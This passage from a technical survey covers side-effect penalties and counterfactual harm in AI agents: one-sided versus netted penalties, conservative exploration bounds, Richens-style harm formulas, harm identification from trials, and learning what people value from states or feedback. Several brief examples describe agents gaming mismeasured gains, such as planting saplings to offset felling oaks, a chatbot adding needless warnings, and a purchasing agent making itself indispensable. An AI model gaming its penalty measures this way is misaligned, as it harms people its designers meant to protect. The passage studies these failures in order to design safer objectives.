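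Newer work tracks gains and losses more carefully. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, uses a "reserve ledger" that separates the evidence about an option from the deficit the agent is allowed to run. As evidence improves, the method re-examines earlier decisions but keeps the credit it has already certified. In *SHPRR* (2026), an attempt that beats the baseline "replenishes rather than depletes the budget". This credit depends on the reward the agent happened to receive, so a lucky draw from a poor option also refills the budget. *SHPRR* also limits the number of attempts, because an agent with a good option could otherwise keep sampling for ever.

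### A surplus above a fixed baseline

A one-sided penalty gives no credit for gains, but under a fixed baseline an agent can still use earlier gains to offset later losses, because the higher value remains part of the current state. If an agent has raised a source of value to 5 above the baseline, it can then destroy 5 units of that value before d becomes positive.

In the conveyor-belt example, a second fall after the rescue would have gone unpenalized because it would only have returned the vase to the baseline. The problem is worse when one source of value covers many things. If the source is the number of trees in a park, an agent that plants five saplings can cut down five old oaks without penalty. Discarding gains for each source before adding the sources together doesn't prevent this, because the saplings and the oaks have already cancelled out in the tree count.

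A stepwise baseline closes the account after every action. Suppose the clinic's supply starts at 10 and stays where it is unless the agent changes it. Three histories then bring these charges, with the budget rule (here without the 10 per cent allowance) for comparison:

| Supply on successive evenings | One-sided, fixed baseline of 10 | One-sided, stepwise baseline | Running budget |
|---|---|---|---|
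| 15, 10 | 0 | 5 | allowed |
| 5, 10 | 5 | 5 | violated |
| 15, 15, 0 | 10 | 15 | allowed |

The fixed baseline penalizes the agent only for falling below 10, so the agent can use up its surplus without penalty. The running budget is more permissive, because two good evenings can offset one with no medicine at all. The stepwise baseline penalizes every reduction, even of something the agent provided itself.

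Whether that is right depends on what has happened in between. If nobody noticed the extra 5 units, taking them away leaves people where they would have been without the agent. If the clinic has admitted more patients in the meantime, the same cut does harm. The stepwise baseline protects these patients, but it could also let the clinic's purchasing agent make itself indispensable.

### Closing the account after each episode

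Designers can also take a middle course and let gains offset losses within an episode but not across episodes. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) do this in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* for simulated treatment of sepsis and HIV, where each episode is one patient. Their agent explores, but a conservative policy overrides it when the loss for that patient would exceed a set amount. Good results with earlier patients don't increase that amount.

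Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, studied whether learning slows when an agent can't use gains from earlier episodes to offset later losses. Their agent starts from a known safe policy and mixes in a more ambitious one only as far as a pessimistic estimate of the result stays above the threshold. They proved that the total reward lost while learning grows with the number of episodes at nearly the lowest possible rate, the same as for an agent with no safety limit.

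The limit adds only a fixed loss. Let κ be the shortfall from the baseline that the designers tolerate, and Δ the distance from the baseline policy to the best one. Comparing Li and colleagues' bound with the best known bound for an agent that can save, the fixed loss is larger by a factor of about

(κ + Δ)/κ

If Δ is four times κ, refusing to let the agent save makes this part five times as large, though the part doesn't grow as learning continues. These results weaken the claim that an agent must be free to offset losses with gains over time to learn well, but only for small, finite environments where the agent starts with a safe policy.

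The limit applies to the expected total for an episode, so gains and losses within the episode can still cancel out. For example, a robot could do damage at one step and make up for it at the next.

### Gains for some, losses for others

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) lets some agents' gains offset other agents' losses within a round, but doesn't let a good round offset a bad one. A network of agents chooses a common action in each round, and the reward averaged over the agents must reach a set fraction of the baseline every time. Suppose three agents would each get 10 from the baseline action, and the fraction is 0.9. An action that gives them 20, 20 and −13 is allowed because the average is 9.

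Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, set out to make an agent take account of those who will act after it has finished. The agent has a set of value functions, each of which gives the future reward that some other agent, or group of agents, could expect from the state the first agent leaves behind. One version of their method adds the average of these values to the agent's own reward. Another adds only the lowest of them. A third adds

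Σ_V P(V) · min(V(final state), V(starting state))

where P(V) is the probability of each value function. As in the future-tasks method, taking the smaller value has the same effect as a one-sided penalty, here with the starting state as the baseline. The difference from relative reachability is that the sources of value belong to others.

The three versions lead to different behavior in an example with a doll. Several agents enter a gridworld from different places, and each wants to play with the doll. The first agent can choose where to leave it for the rest. With the average, it moves the doll closer to most of them. With the lowest value, it puts the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the one-sided version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6 and the others' gains cannot offset that loss.

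Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that even the one-sided version might let an agent cause harm and do "just enough good to counterbalance" it. The formula treats each value function separately, but it doesn't separate the events that affect the same one. If the agent blocks one person's path and leaves that person a useful tool, the two effects cancel within a single value function. If one value function describes a whole group, a gain to one member can offset a loss to another. The designer's choice of value functions therefore determines whose gains and losses can cancel.

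Another version of their method gives each agent a separate weight, which they call a caring coefficient. In one example, three agents are heading to an exit, and the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through. Agent 1 crosses the garden if the weight on agent 2 is 0, and goes around it if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, agent 1 loses 50 to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer way.

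Here one agent's gain outweighs losses to two others, but only because of the weight. Keeping agent 3 out saves agent 2 a loss of 20, which agent 1 counts as 200. With equal weights, the fence wouldn't be worth building. If agent 3 would otherwise have crossed the garden, a one-sided penalty would give agent 1 no reason to build the fence at any weight, because the protection would be a gain for agent 2 and the detour a loss for agent 3.

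An agent often needs to put only a little weight on others to show them ordinary consideration. In another of their gridworlds, two agents need the same key. A selfish first agent leaves with it and scores −24, while the second agent, unable to finish, scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it if its weight on the second exceeds 1/90.

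Adding over people also raises a problem of scale, since one person may score in tens and another in thousands. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognise this as a general difficulty. Discarding gains before adding removes part of it, because the designer doesn't have to decide whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. The designer must still compare different people's losses.

### Trades worth allowing

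The argument for netting gains against losses is that almost every useful change makes something worse for someone. If moving the doll saved five agents three steps each and added one step for a sixth, most people would move it, but an agent that counts only the added step would leave it in place.

The same issue arises when a loss comes before a gain. Suppose a surgeon's incision lowers a patient's health from 6 to 4, and the completed operation raises it to 9. A penalty that compares health just before and just after each step would charge 2 for the incision and give no credit for the cure. If the designer scores the operation as a whole, the patient has gained 3 and there is no charge. Offsetting the loss against the gain is plainly right here, because both fall to the same patient and the gain required the loss. But curing one patient doesn't entitle a surgeon to injure the next. A designer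 can respect both judgements by scoring each operation as a whole and discarding any net gains before adding up the scores across patients.

Even if the penalty does not net gains against losses, the agent can still accept a loss when its task brings enough reward, as with the eggs for the omelette. If the designer wants the doll moved, the task can include a reward for shorter walks. The gains then count because the designer chose to reward them, and the penalty still includes the sixth agent's extra step. This works only for gains that the designer has thought of, which is a real limitation in unfamiliar surroundings.

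One argument against netting is that gains can be mismeasured. If gains can offset losses, an agent has a reason to look for the easiest thing that the measure scores as a gain. The invented chatbot used needless warnings this way, and the park-keeping agent used saplings. Errors in scoring gains then let the agent offset real harm. Such errors matter much less if the penalty discards gains first, although an agent can still exploit a harm that the measure misses.

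Designers could let gains offset losses in part, with each unit of gain cancelling only a fraction ρ of a unit of loss. For a loss of 4 and a gain of 5, the remaining penalty is max(4 − 5ρ, 0), which is 1.5 at ρ = ½ and reaches zero at ρ = 0.8. They could also cap how much the gain in any one case can offset, as Pandit and colleagues' scores between 0 and 1 do in effect. Either rule leaves room for trades in which the benefit is much larger than the harm. But enough small gains could still add up to offset a severe injury, so where losses are grave or fall on people who share none of the benefit, discarding gains before summing is safer.

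## Harm measured against what would have happened

Causal theories of harm compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Under the most widely accepted theory, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Making them better off counts as a benefit, so harm by definition includes only changes for the worse. These theories need someone to supply an explicit utility function to rank states, whereas relative reachability derives its ranking from what an agent can reach.

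### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into mathematics. An agent takes an action a, which leads to an outcome y. The designers choose a default action for comparison, such as giving no treatment. The harm is

h = Σ_y* P(y* | a, y) · max(U(y*) − U(y), 0)

Here U is the affected person's utility function, and y* runs over the outcomes the default action might have had. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y* in this case, given what actually happened. The difference U(y*) − U(y) is d, with the default outcome as the baseline. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

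The probabilities come from a structural causal model. Such a model contains background factors, such as a patient's allergies, and a rule that computes the outcome from these factors and the action. Changing the action while keeping the factors fixed shows what would have happened to the same patient. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this kind of baseline, with random events held fixed, for their future-tasks method.

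### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

In Richens and colleagues' main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent, who are allergic to it.

| Action | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
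|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (default) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the model, the allergy is unrelated to the chance of recovering without treatment, so half of the allergic patients would have lived without it. This gives treatment 2 a harm of 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, the average gain over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the average gain for any action. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept an extra unit of harm for an extra unit of benefit.

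To change that, they subtract a penalty and maximise the expected value of

U − λh

The weight λ sets how averse the agent is to harm. The agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent still uses it as long as λ is below 3.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has made an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 through a clever trade, or cancel it and return $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and under a heavy enough penalty it cancels the investment, because the variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause. A harm-averse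 assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so the trade does no harm. But it makes the trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected gain of $1,900 outweighs the penalty for an expected harm of about $158.

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Giving up 2 per cent of the average effect could remove 90 per cent of the harm. The calculation assumes that the random noise in a patient's response would have been the same at any dose, so it cancels out of the comparison. No trial can check this assumption directly, because no patient receives two doses at once.

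For agents that act repeatedly, they suggest subtracting λh from the reward at every step. Their formula compares rewards over only one step, so it would miss delayed harm, as when the vase is dropped from a tall building. A dangerous default action also lets harm go unpenalized, just as an unsafe inaction baseline does.

### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Most learning systems maximise what Richens and colleagues call a factual objective, a score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their central theorem is that for every factual objective, the link between actions and outcomes could change so that maximising the objective leads to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent is retrained after the change.

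The theorem requires a default action and at least two others. Outcomes must also matter enough that the best result of any of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. This rules out, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated. The proof also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

Two treatments, A and B, illustrate the idea of the proof. Each saves 80 per cent of patients, half of whom would recover untreated. A has a harm of 0.1 in both of two possible worlds. In the first world, everyone who dies under B would have died anyway, so B has no harm. In the second, all of them would have recovered untreated, so B has a harm of 0.2. A factual objective gives the same ranking in both worlds because the recovery rates are the same. Whichever treatment it favours, the ranking is wrong in one world,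 since B is less harmful in the first and A in the second.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses between A and B. The theorem does not apply to an objective that rewards only the default action, because the default action has zero harm compared with itself. Such an objective makes the agent useless, as Shah's deliberately bad penalty does. The theorem also shows only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely.

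The objective U − λh never favours a strictly harmful action, because an alternative with at least as much utility and less harm would score higher. However, the agent can compute h only if it knows which of the two worlds it is in. It cannot determine that from the recovery rates, and changing the objective does not provide that information.

### What a trial can reveal

Researchers can estimate a treatment's average effect by comparing a treated group with an untreated one. They cannot estimate the average loss alone in this way, because it depends on which patients would have done well without treatment. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a change after which half of people succeed, just as before. Applied to recovery, several populations fit these figures:

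| Population | Recover either way | Recover only untreated | Recover only treated | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects nobody | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Treatment affects everybody | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The treatment harms the people in the third column, who make up anything from 0 to 50 per cent of the population. A larger trial would not narrow this range. If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the share harmed lies between

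max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For both treatments in Richens and colleagues' example, the range is 0 to 0.2. The exact figures of 0 and 0.1 came from knowing how the treatments work. When nobody knows this, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in the penalty. Both treatments then score 0.8 − 0.2λ, and the agent withholds both once λ exceeds 1.5, even though treatment 1 never harms anyone.

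Information about individuals can narrow the range. Suppose that half of the patients are young and half are old. Among the young, 80 per cent recover untreated and 20 per cent treated, and the figures are reversed among the old. The overall recovery rate is still 50 per cent with or without treatment, but applying the formula to each group and averaging gives a range of 30 to 50 per cent. The lower limit is a one-sided comparison of group averages, which counts only the harm that remains after gains and losses cancel within each group.

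Kallus applied this method to data from a French experiment with unemployed people. Moving them from private to public job counselling slightly raised average employment. The data were compatible with no harm to anyone until the analysis included personal characteristics. The lower limit on the share harmed was then above zero, even allowing for sampling error, so the change must have harmed some people, though the data could not identify them. Kallus also proved that the exact share harmed can be known only in special cases, such as when the outcome of one of the two options is certain for nearly every type of person.

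In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) found the same obstacle when they gave a death caused by treatment more weight than a failure to save a life. A two-sided penalty has the same problem, because |d| also depends on how the two outcomes are paired in each person. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that researchers can estimate a loss if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. The difference d has that form, but max(d, 0) and |d| do not.

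Simply counting the people harmed causes a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare three options for tuberculosis in an invented example, with outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
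| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose. They will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, since at least half of patients gain each time. But at least two thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the doctors will then switch back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility instead, which ranks the treatments consistently but lets one patient's cure offset another's death.

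The objective U − λh cannot produce this circle when λ is positive, because leaving the default scores higher only if average utility rises by more than λ times the harm, and average utility cannot keep rising all the way round. In the tuberculosis example, the objective would select whichever option was the default. The circle is more of a concern for methods that count cases of harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, defines both the share of people harmed and the size of their losses, but concentrates on the share, in which a mild rash and a death count the same.

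### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent that takes the default can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, h is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a moral verdict, and that the right comparison here is giving no treatment.

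Beckers and colleagues instead compare the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being that need not result from any particular action. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below this level and taking that action instead of an alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. The causal condition prevents absurd results. For example, a successful operation that can only temporarily relieve a fatal disease leaves the patient below the default of good health, but it does no harm because the alternatives would have been worse.

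The default utility resembles the fixed standard c in the penalty max(c − V(current), 0), with a test of causation added. Beckers and colleagues let social norms and expectations set the default utility. Their main reason is that two situations can have the same causes and utilities but call for different judgements. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip.

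Norms also help explain disagreements about harm. Suppose an automated scanner misses a tumour that a human doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family may compare this outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital may compare it with what was possible under its policy of using the scanner, which is more accurate overall. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage and give no general recipe for choosing the default. The designer of a penalty therefore has to make that difficult choice, and an institution could reduce its measured harm by setting a low default.

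### Withheld benefits and harm that would have happened anyway

Philosophers test such theories on a case in which Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple counterfactual comparison counts keeping them as harm. Both theories avoid this result because their default is that Robin gets no clubs. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, Beckers and colleagues change the default and count the refusal as harm. Richens and colleagues do the same for a shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for.

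They also describe a version that is harder for the rival theory. Alice keeps her golf clubs, not knowing that giving one to Bob would deter a robber, and Bob is robbed. To count the robbery as harm, the theory must set the default utility higher than the utility of being robbed. But that default also implies that Alice harmed Bob, because giving him a club would have prevented the robbery. Assigning each person a default action avoids this problem. Alice's default is to keep her clubs, and the robber's is to leave Bob alone.

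Harm that would have happened anyway creates the opposite problem. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, so the formula for h gives zero. A one-sided side-effect penalty is also zero when the agent breaks a vase that would be broken in the inaction baseline too.

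Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees. If we hold that fixed and suppose the drone had not bombed the camp, the refugees would have lived, so the bombing harmed them. For a similar case with two rival robbers, Richens and colleagues use a path-specific version of their formula, which counts the direct effect of one robber's action on the victim but not the effect of keeping the other robber away.

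Holding facts fixed can also lead to overcounting harm. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier during a rescue attempt, and a second sniper shoots because no rescue is attempted. The soldier would have died either way. But the first sniper did not in fact shoot, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

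The path-specific formula avoids this verdict only if someone chooses the right paths. Richens and colleagues admit that two cases with the same causal structure can need different choices. A thief who steals $1 from someone, and so prevents a rival from stealing $2, seems to do harm, which the direct path captures. A person who shoots a captive to prevent death by torture seems to do no harm, which the total effect captures. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. The objection matters for an automated penalty because its designer must choose the paths in advance, and the causal structure does not determine the choice. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives limits for the share of people harmed along direct and indirect paths, but it too calls notions of harm "inherently normative".

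### Limiting the harm done by a shortlist

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez applied a one-sided definition of harm to software that helps people classify images. The software gives a person a shortlist of labels, and the person must choose from it. This restriction can raise average accuracy, but it harms someone who would have chosen correctly alone and now chooses wrongly. The researchers discarded gains for each image before averaging.

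Under Richens and colleagues' definition, one would start from decisions people made with the software and ask how they would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues instead start from decisions people made alone and ask what the software would have changed, so they can estimate harm before anyone uses it.

To do so, they assume that removing wrong labels never turns a person's correct answer into an incorrect one. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would have answered correctly alone and the shortlist omits the correct label. No experiment can verify this assumption, because it concerns the same person making the same decision under two conditions. Experiments can test the weaker assumption that removing wrong labels does not lower the average success rate, but that assumption gives only a range for the harm.

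Suppose people working without a shortlist label 770 of 1,000 images correctly. The shortlist omits the correct label for 30 of these, but includes it for 200 of the images they got wrong. Under the strong assumption, the harm is 3 per cent. Under the weak assumption, it is between 3 and 23 per cent, because people using the shortlist could mislabel up to 200 more images that they would have labelled correctly without it. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the lower and upper bounds was often large in practice.

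The method chooses the length of the shortlists from a sample of past decisions, with a safety margin that depends on the sample's size. With 99 decisions and a limit of 5 per cent, it allows at most four harmful cases in the sample. Under the strong assumption, this keeps expected harm within the limit for new decisions of the same kind.

They tested the method on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, using 32,431 decisions that 145 people had made alone. A second data set contained 194,407 decisions that 2,751 people had made with shortlists. The method usually kept harm within the limit, though it rejected some acceptable settings. Every setting that could remove labels caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a limit of 1 per cent. The main experiments calculated harm under the strong assumption, so they do not test that assumption. The measure counts all wrong labels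 equally, which is reasonable for photographs but not for medical diagnoses, where some mistakes are much worse than others.

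## When better and worse are learned from people

A causal theory of harm needs a utility function. Designers who can't write one down can try to learn it from people by studying the places they live in, asking them about particular changes, or having them compare pairs of outcomes. Each method produces errors. Under a one-sided penalty, the dangerous errors are those that make a harm look like an improvement, because the agent is then not penalized for it, however large the penalty weight.

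### The evidence in an unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have already been acting in most places where a robot will work. If a vase is still intact in a room that someone has used for years, that person has probably taken care not to break it. Lindner and colleagues regard a penalty on all large changes as a coarse use of this fact, whereas Shah and colleagues wanted to find out which changes matter.

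They imagine a person, Alice, who acted for T steps before the robot arrived. The robot sees only the state s₀ that Alice left behind, but it knows how the environment works. It describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features. It also assumes that Alice usually chooses well and errs less when more is at stake. It then looks for the weights θ that make the observed state most probable:

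θ_Alice = the θ that maximises P(s₀ | θ)

The algorithm calculates this probability by adding up the probabilities of every course of action that could have led to s₀. The robot then acts on θ_Alice + λ · θ_task, where θ_task holds the weights its designers specified and λ sets their importance.

In an invented example of the inference, Alice has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The straight route takes three steps and breaks the vase, while the route around it takes five steps. Each step reduces a route's total reward by 1. Alice chooses each route with a probability proportional to e raised to its total reward.

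| Alice's attitude | Reward, straight through | Reward, round the vase | Chance that the vase survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind breakage | −3 | −5 | 0.12 |
| Minds breakage as much as five steps | −8 | −5 | 0.95 |

If the robot at first considers both attitudes equally likely, seeing an intact vase raises the probability that Alice minds to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), or 0.89. The robot would learn nothing about Alice's feelings towards carpets from a carpet that looks the same after either route.

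Shah and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds against three alternatives. Their version of relative reachability was undiscounted and used the inaction baseline.

| Environment | Task reward alone | Penalty on any change in features | Relative reachability | Learned from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Fragile toy train that moves by itself | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
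| Apples to harvest, with no task reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, and the task reward includes the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, and the task reward omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The battery rows show a weakness of measuring harm by lost options. The train needs new batteries to keep running, and the supply can't be refilled. Relative reachability therefore counts using a battery as a loss, even though Alice wants the train to run. The learning robot inferred this preference from the missing battery and the running train.

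But the robot also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because the same evidence fits that explanation almost as well. Similarly, it gave a negative weight to apples on trees. These errors did no damage in the tests, but they could if a designer used the learned weights in a one-sided penalty that treats each feature as a separate source of value. Throwing away the last battery would then count as an improvement because it leaves fewer batteries, and the agent would be penalized only if the train later stopped. A two-sided penalty would apply to throwing the battery away, but also to putting it in the train.

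Shah and colleagues add the learned reward in full, so their robot is also rewarded for improvements. It picked apples without being told to. They doubt whether this is desirable, since a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set. A one-sided penalty would remove the incentive to do the inferred task while still discouraging the robot from spoiling the harvest.

The method's errors also support this more limited use. When the researchers made the algorithm assume that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still learned what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimated how much Alice wanted apples, because gathering only two in a hundred steps suggests she didn't want them much.

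The method failed to protect the vase far from Alice's route because that vase would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it. The robot gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked through this one. When the algorithm allowed for every possible starting place, it considered routes on which Alice might have broken the vase, and the robot went round it. Some other preferences leave no such evidence. People need oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't learn that they want it. With no weight on oxygen, d is zero when oxygen is lost, and neither a one-sided nor a two-sided penalty would protect it.

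These gridworlds had known dynamics and hand-chosen features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models that work backwards from the observed state. In a physics simulator, its agents reproduced a skill after seeing a single state from a skilled performance. This shows that the idea can be used to learn skills outside gridworlds, but not that it can be used to avoid damage there.

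### Asking about particular changes

People can also tell an agent directly what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the agent assume it may not change any feature without permission. In their example, a robot must turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Every other route goes through a closed door, and the robot must first either move one of two boxes or take a long detour around them. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another door elsewhere in the building, because no answer would make it worth changing them.

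Since questions tire people, the robot may ask about only a few features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose the carpet route is worth 10, the route past the first box 8, the route past the second box 7, the long way round 3, and leaving the switch alone 0. If the robot may ask about two features, some of its choices compare as follows:

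| Features in the question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | carpet forbidden, door and first box allowed | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Carpet and first box | carpet forbidden, door and first box allowed | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Door and first box | only the carpet allowed | 10 − 0 = 10 |

It therefore asks about the carpet and the door. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers look for the fewest questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

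An agent of this kind avoids unknown changes whether they are better or worse, so its ignorance slows it down instead of causing damage. However, permission to change a feature covers changes for the worse as well as for the better. Someone who lets the robot change a door may be happy for it to close the door but not to leave it open for the cat to escape. Zhang and colleagues note that people could restrict permission to particular values of a feature, but they leave this out for simplicity.

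*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that learns a numerical penalty instead of a list of permissions. The agent first works out how well it can do its task. It may then give up a fixed amount of that performance, called the slack, to reduce side effects as far as possible, so the designer doesn't have to choose β. In most of the paper's forms of feedback, acceptable actions get a penalty of zero and unacceptable ones a fixed positive penalty. An improvement therefore gets the same zero penalty as an action that changes nothing, which makes the learned penalty one-sided from the start.

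Each form of feedback leads to its own errors:

| Feedback | Rule for learning from it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | every harmful action is equally bad | can't choose the lesser harm |
| Lenient approval | only severely harmful actions are bad | leaves mild harm free |
| Correction | every action except the suggested one is bad | penalizes harmless alternatives |
| Demonstration | departing from the person's action is bad | gives no information about places the person didn't visit |

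Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these kinds of feedback in simulations of pushing a box near a rug and driving past puddles. Learning from corrections took the fewest samples. Strict approval greatly reduced damage after 500 queries, while lenient approval did less well because it left out mild harms. More demonstrations didn't always help. When some damage was unavoidable, strict approval also did worse, because the agent couldn't tell mild damage from severe.

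They also adapted Krakovna's penalty formula to use a learned model of side effects. The adapted formula performed poorly however much feedback the model had received. With a perfect model, it did much better, sometimes almost as well as an agent that knew all the side effects in advance. This suggests that errors in the learned scores caused most of the poor performance.

In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose where to ask and what kind of feedback to request, taking into account how much effort an answer takes and how likely the person is to give one. In simulation, this reduced the feedback the robot needed to learn to avoid damage. They also tried the method with 30 people and a real robot arm. Their model initially predicts that every action is safe, the opposite of the rule Zhang and colleagues use. Until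 feedback corrects that prediction, the agent has no reason to avoid a harmful action.

In one feedback format, a person picks the safer of two actions, and the robot labels that action acceptable and the other unacceptable. When both actions would break something, the robot learns that one of the breakages is acceptable, and when neither would, it learns to avoid a harmless action.

### Comparisons without a zero point

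The fault lies in turning a comparison into two absolute labels. The Bradley–Terry model, which many developers use to train reward models for language models, avoids this step. It gives each item a score u and predicts people's choices from the difference between scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

When two items have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. When the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring item 73 per cent of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

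Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same number to every score doesn't change its predictions. Three outcomes with scores of 3, 2 and 1 could just as well be scored −1, −2 and −3. A designer who treated scores below zero as harmful and set the penalty to max(−u, 0) would penalize none of the outcomes under the first set of scores, but would give them penalties of 1, 2 and 3 under the second. The problem is worse for language models because people usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

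To tell whether an outcome is worse than the baseline, designers need to include the baseline among the items people compare. If people prefer the baseline to the outcome 73 per cent of the time, then d = u(baseline) − u(outcome) = 1, and any constant added to u cancels. The comparison is easy when the baseline is a starting state that people can see. An inaction baseline is harder, because someone has to simulate or describe what would have happened. Alternatively, people can label items as safe or unsafe as well as comparing them, which is how Safe RLHF gave its harm score a zero point.

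A reference item settles the sign of d but not how serious a loss is, because Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently people choose one option over another. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer a clean cup to a stained one, but only 90 per cent prefer a clean river to a polluted one, perhaps because some misread the description. The score differences are ln 99 ≈ 4.6 for the cup and ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the river, so the penalty for staining a cup would be about twice the penalty for polluting a river.

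Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) trains language models on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, rather than on pairs. For each answer, the method measures how much more likely the new model is to write it than the original model was, and compares this with the average shift over the new model's own answers. Training pushes good answers above that reference point and bad ones below it. Separate weights let designers make bad answers count for more, as losses count for more than gains in Kahneman and Tversky's psychology. But good answers still earn credit, with diminishing returns as they rise above the reference. The reference is based on the model's probabilities, not the state of the world, so the method doesn't supply a baseline for side effects.

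### Searching among noisy scores

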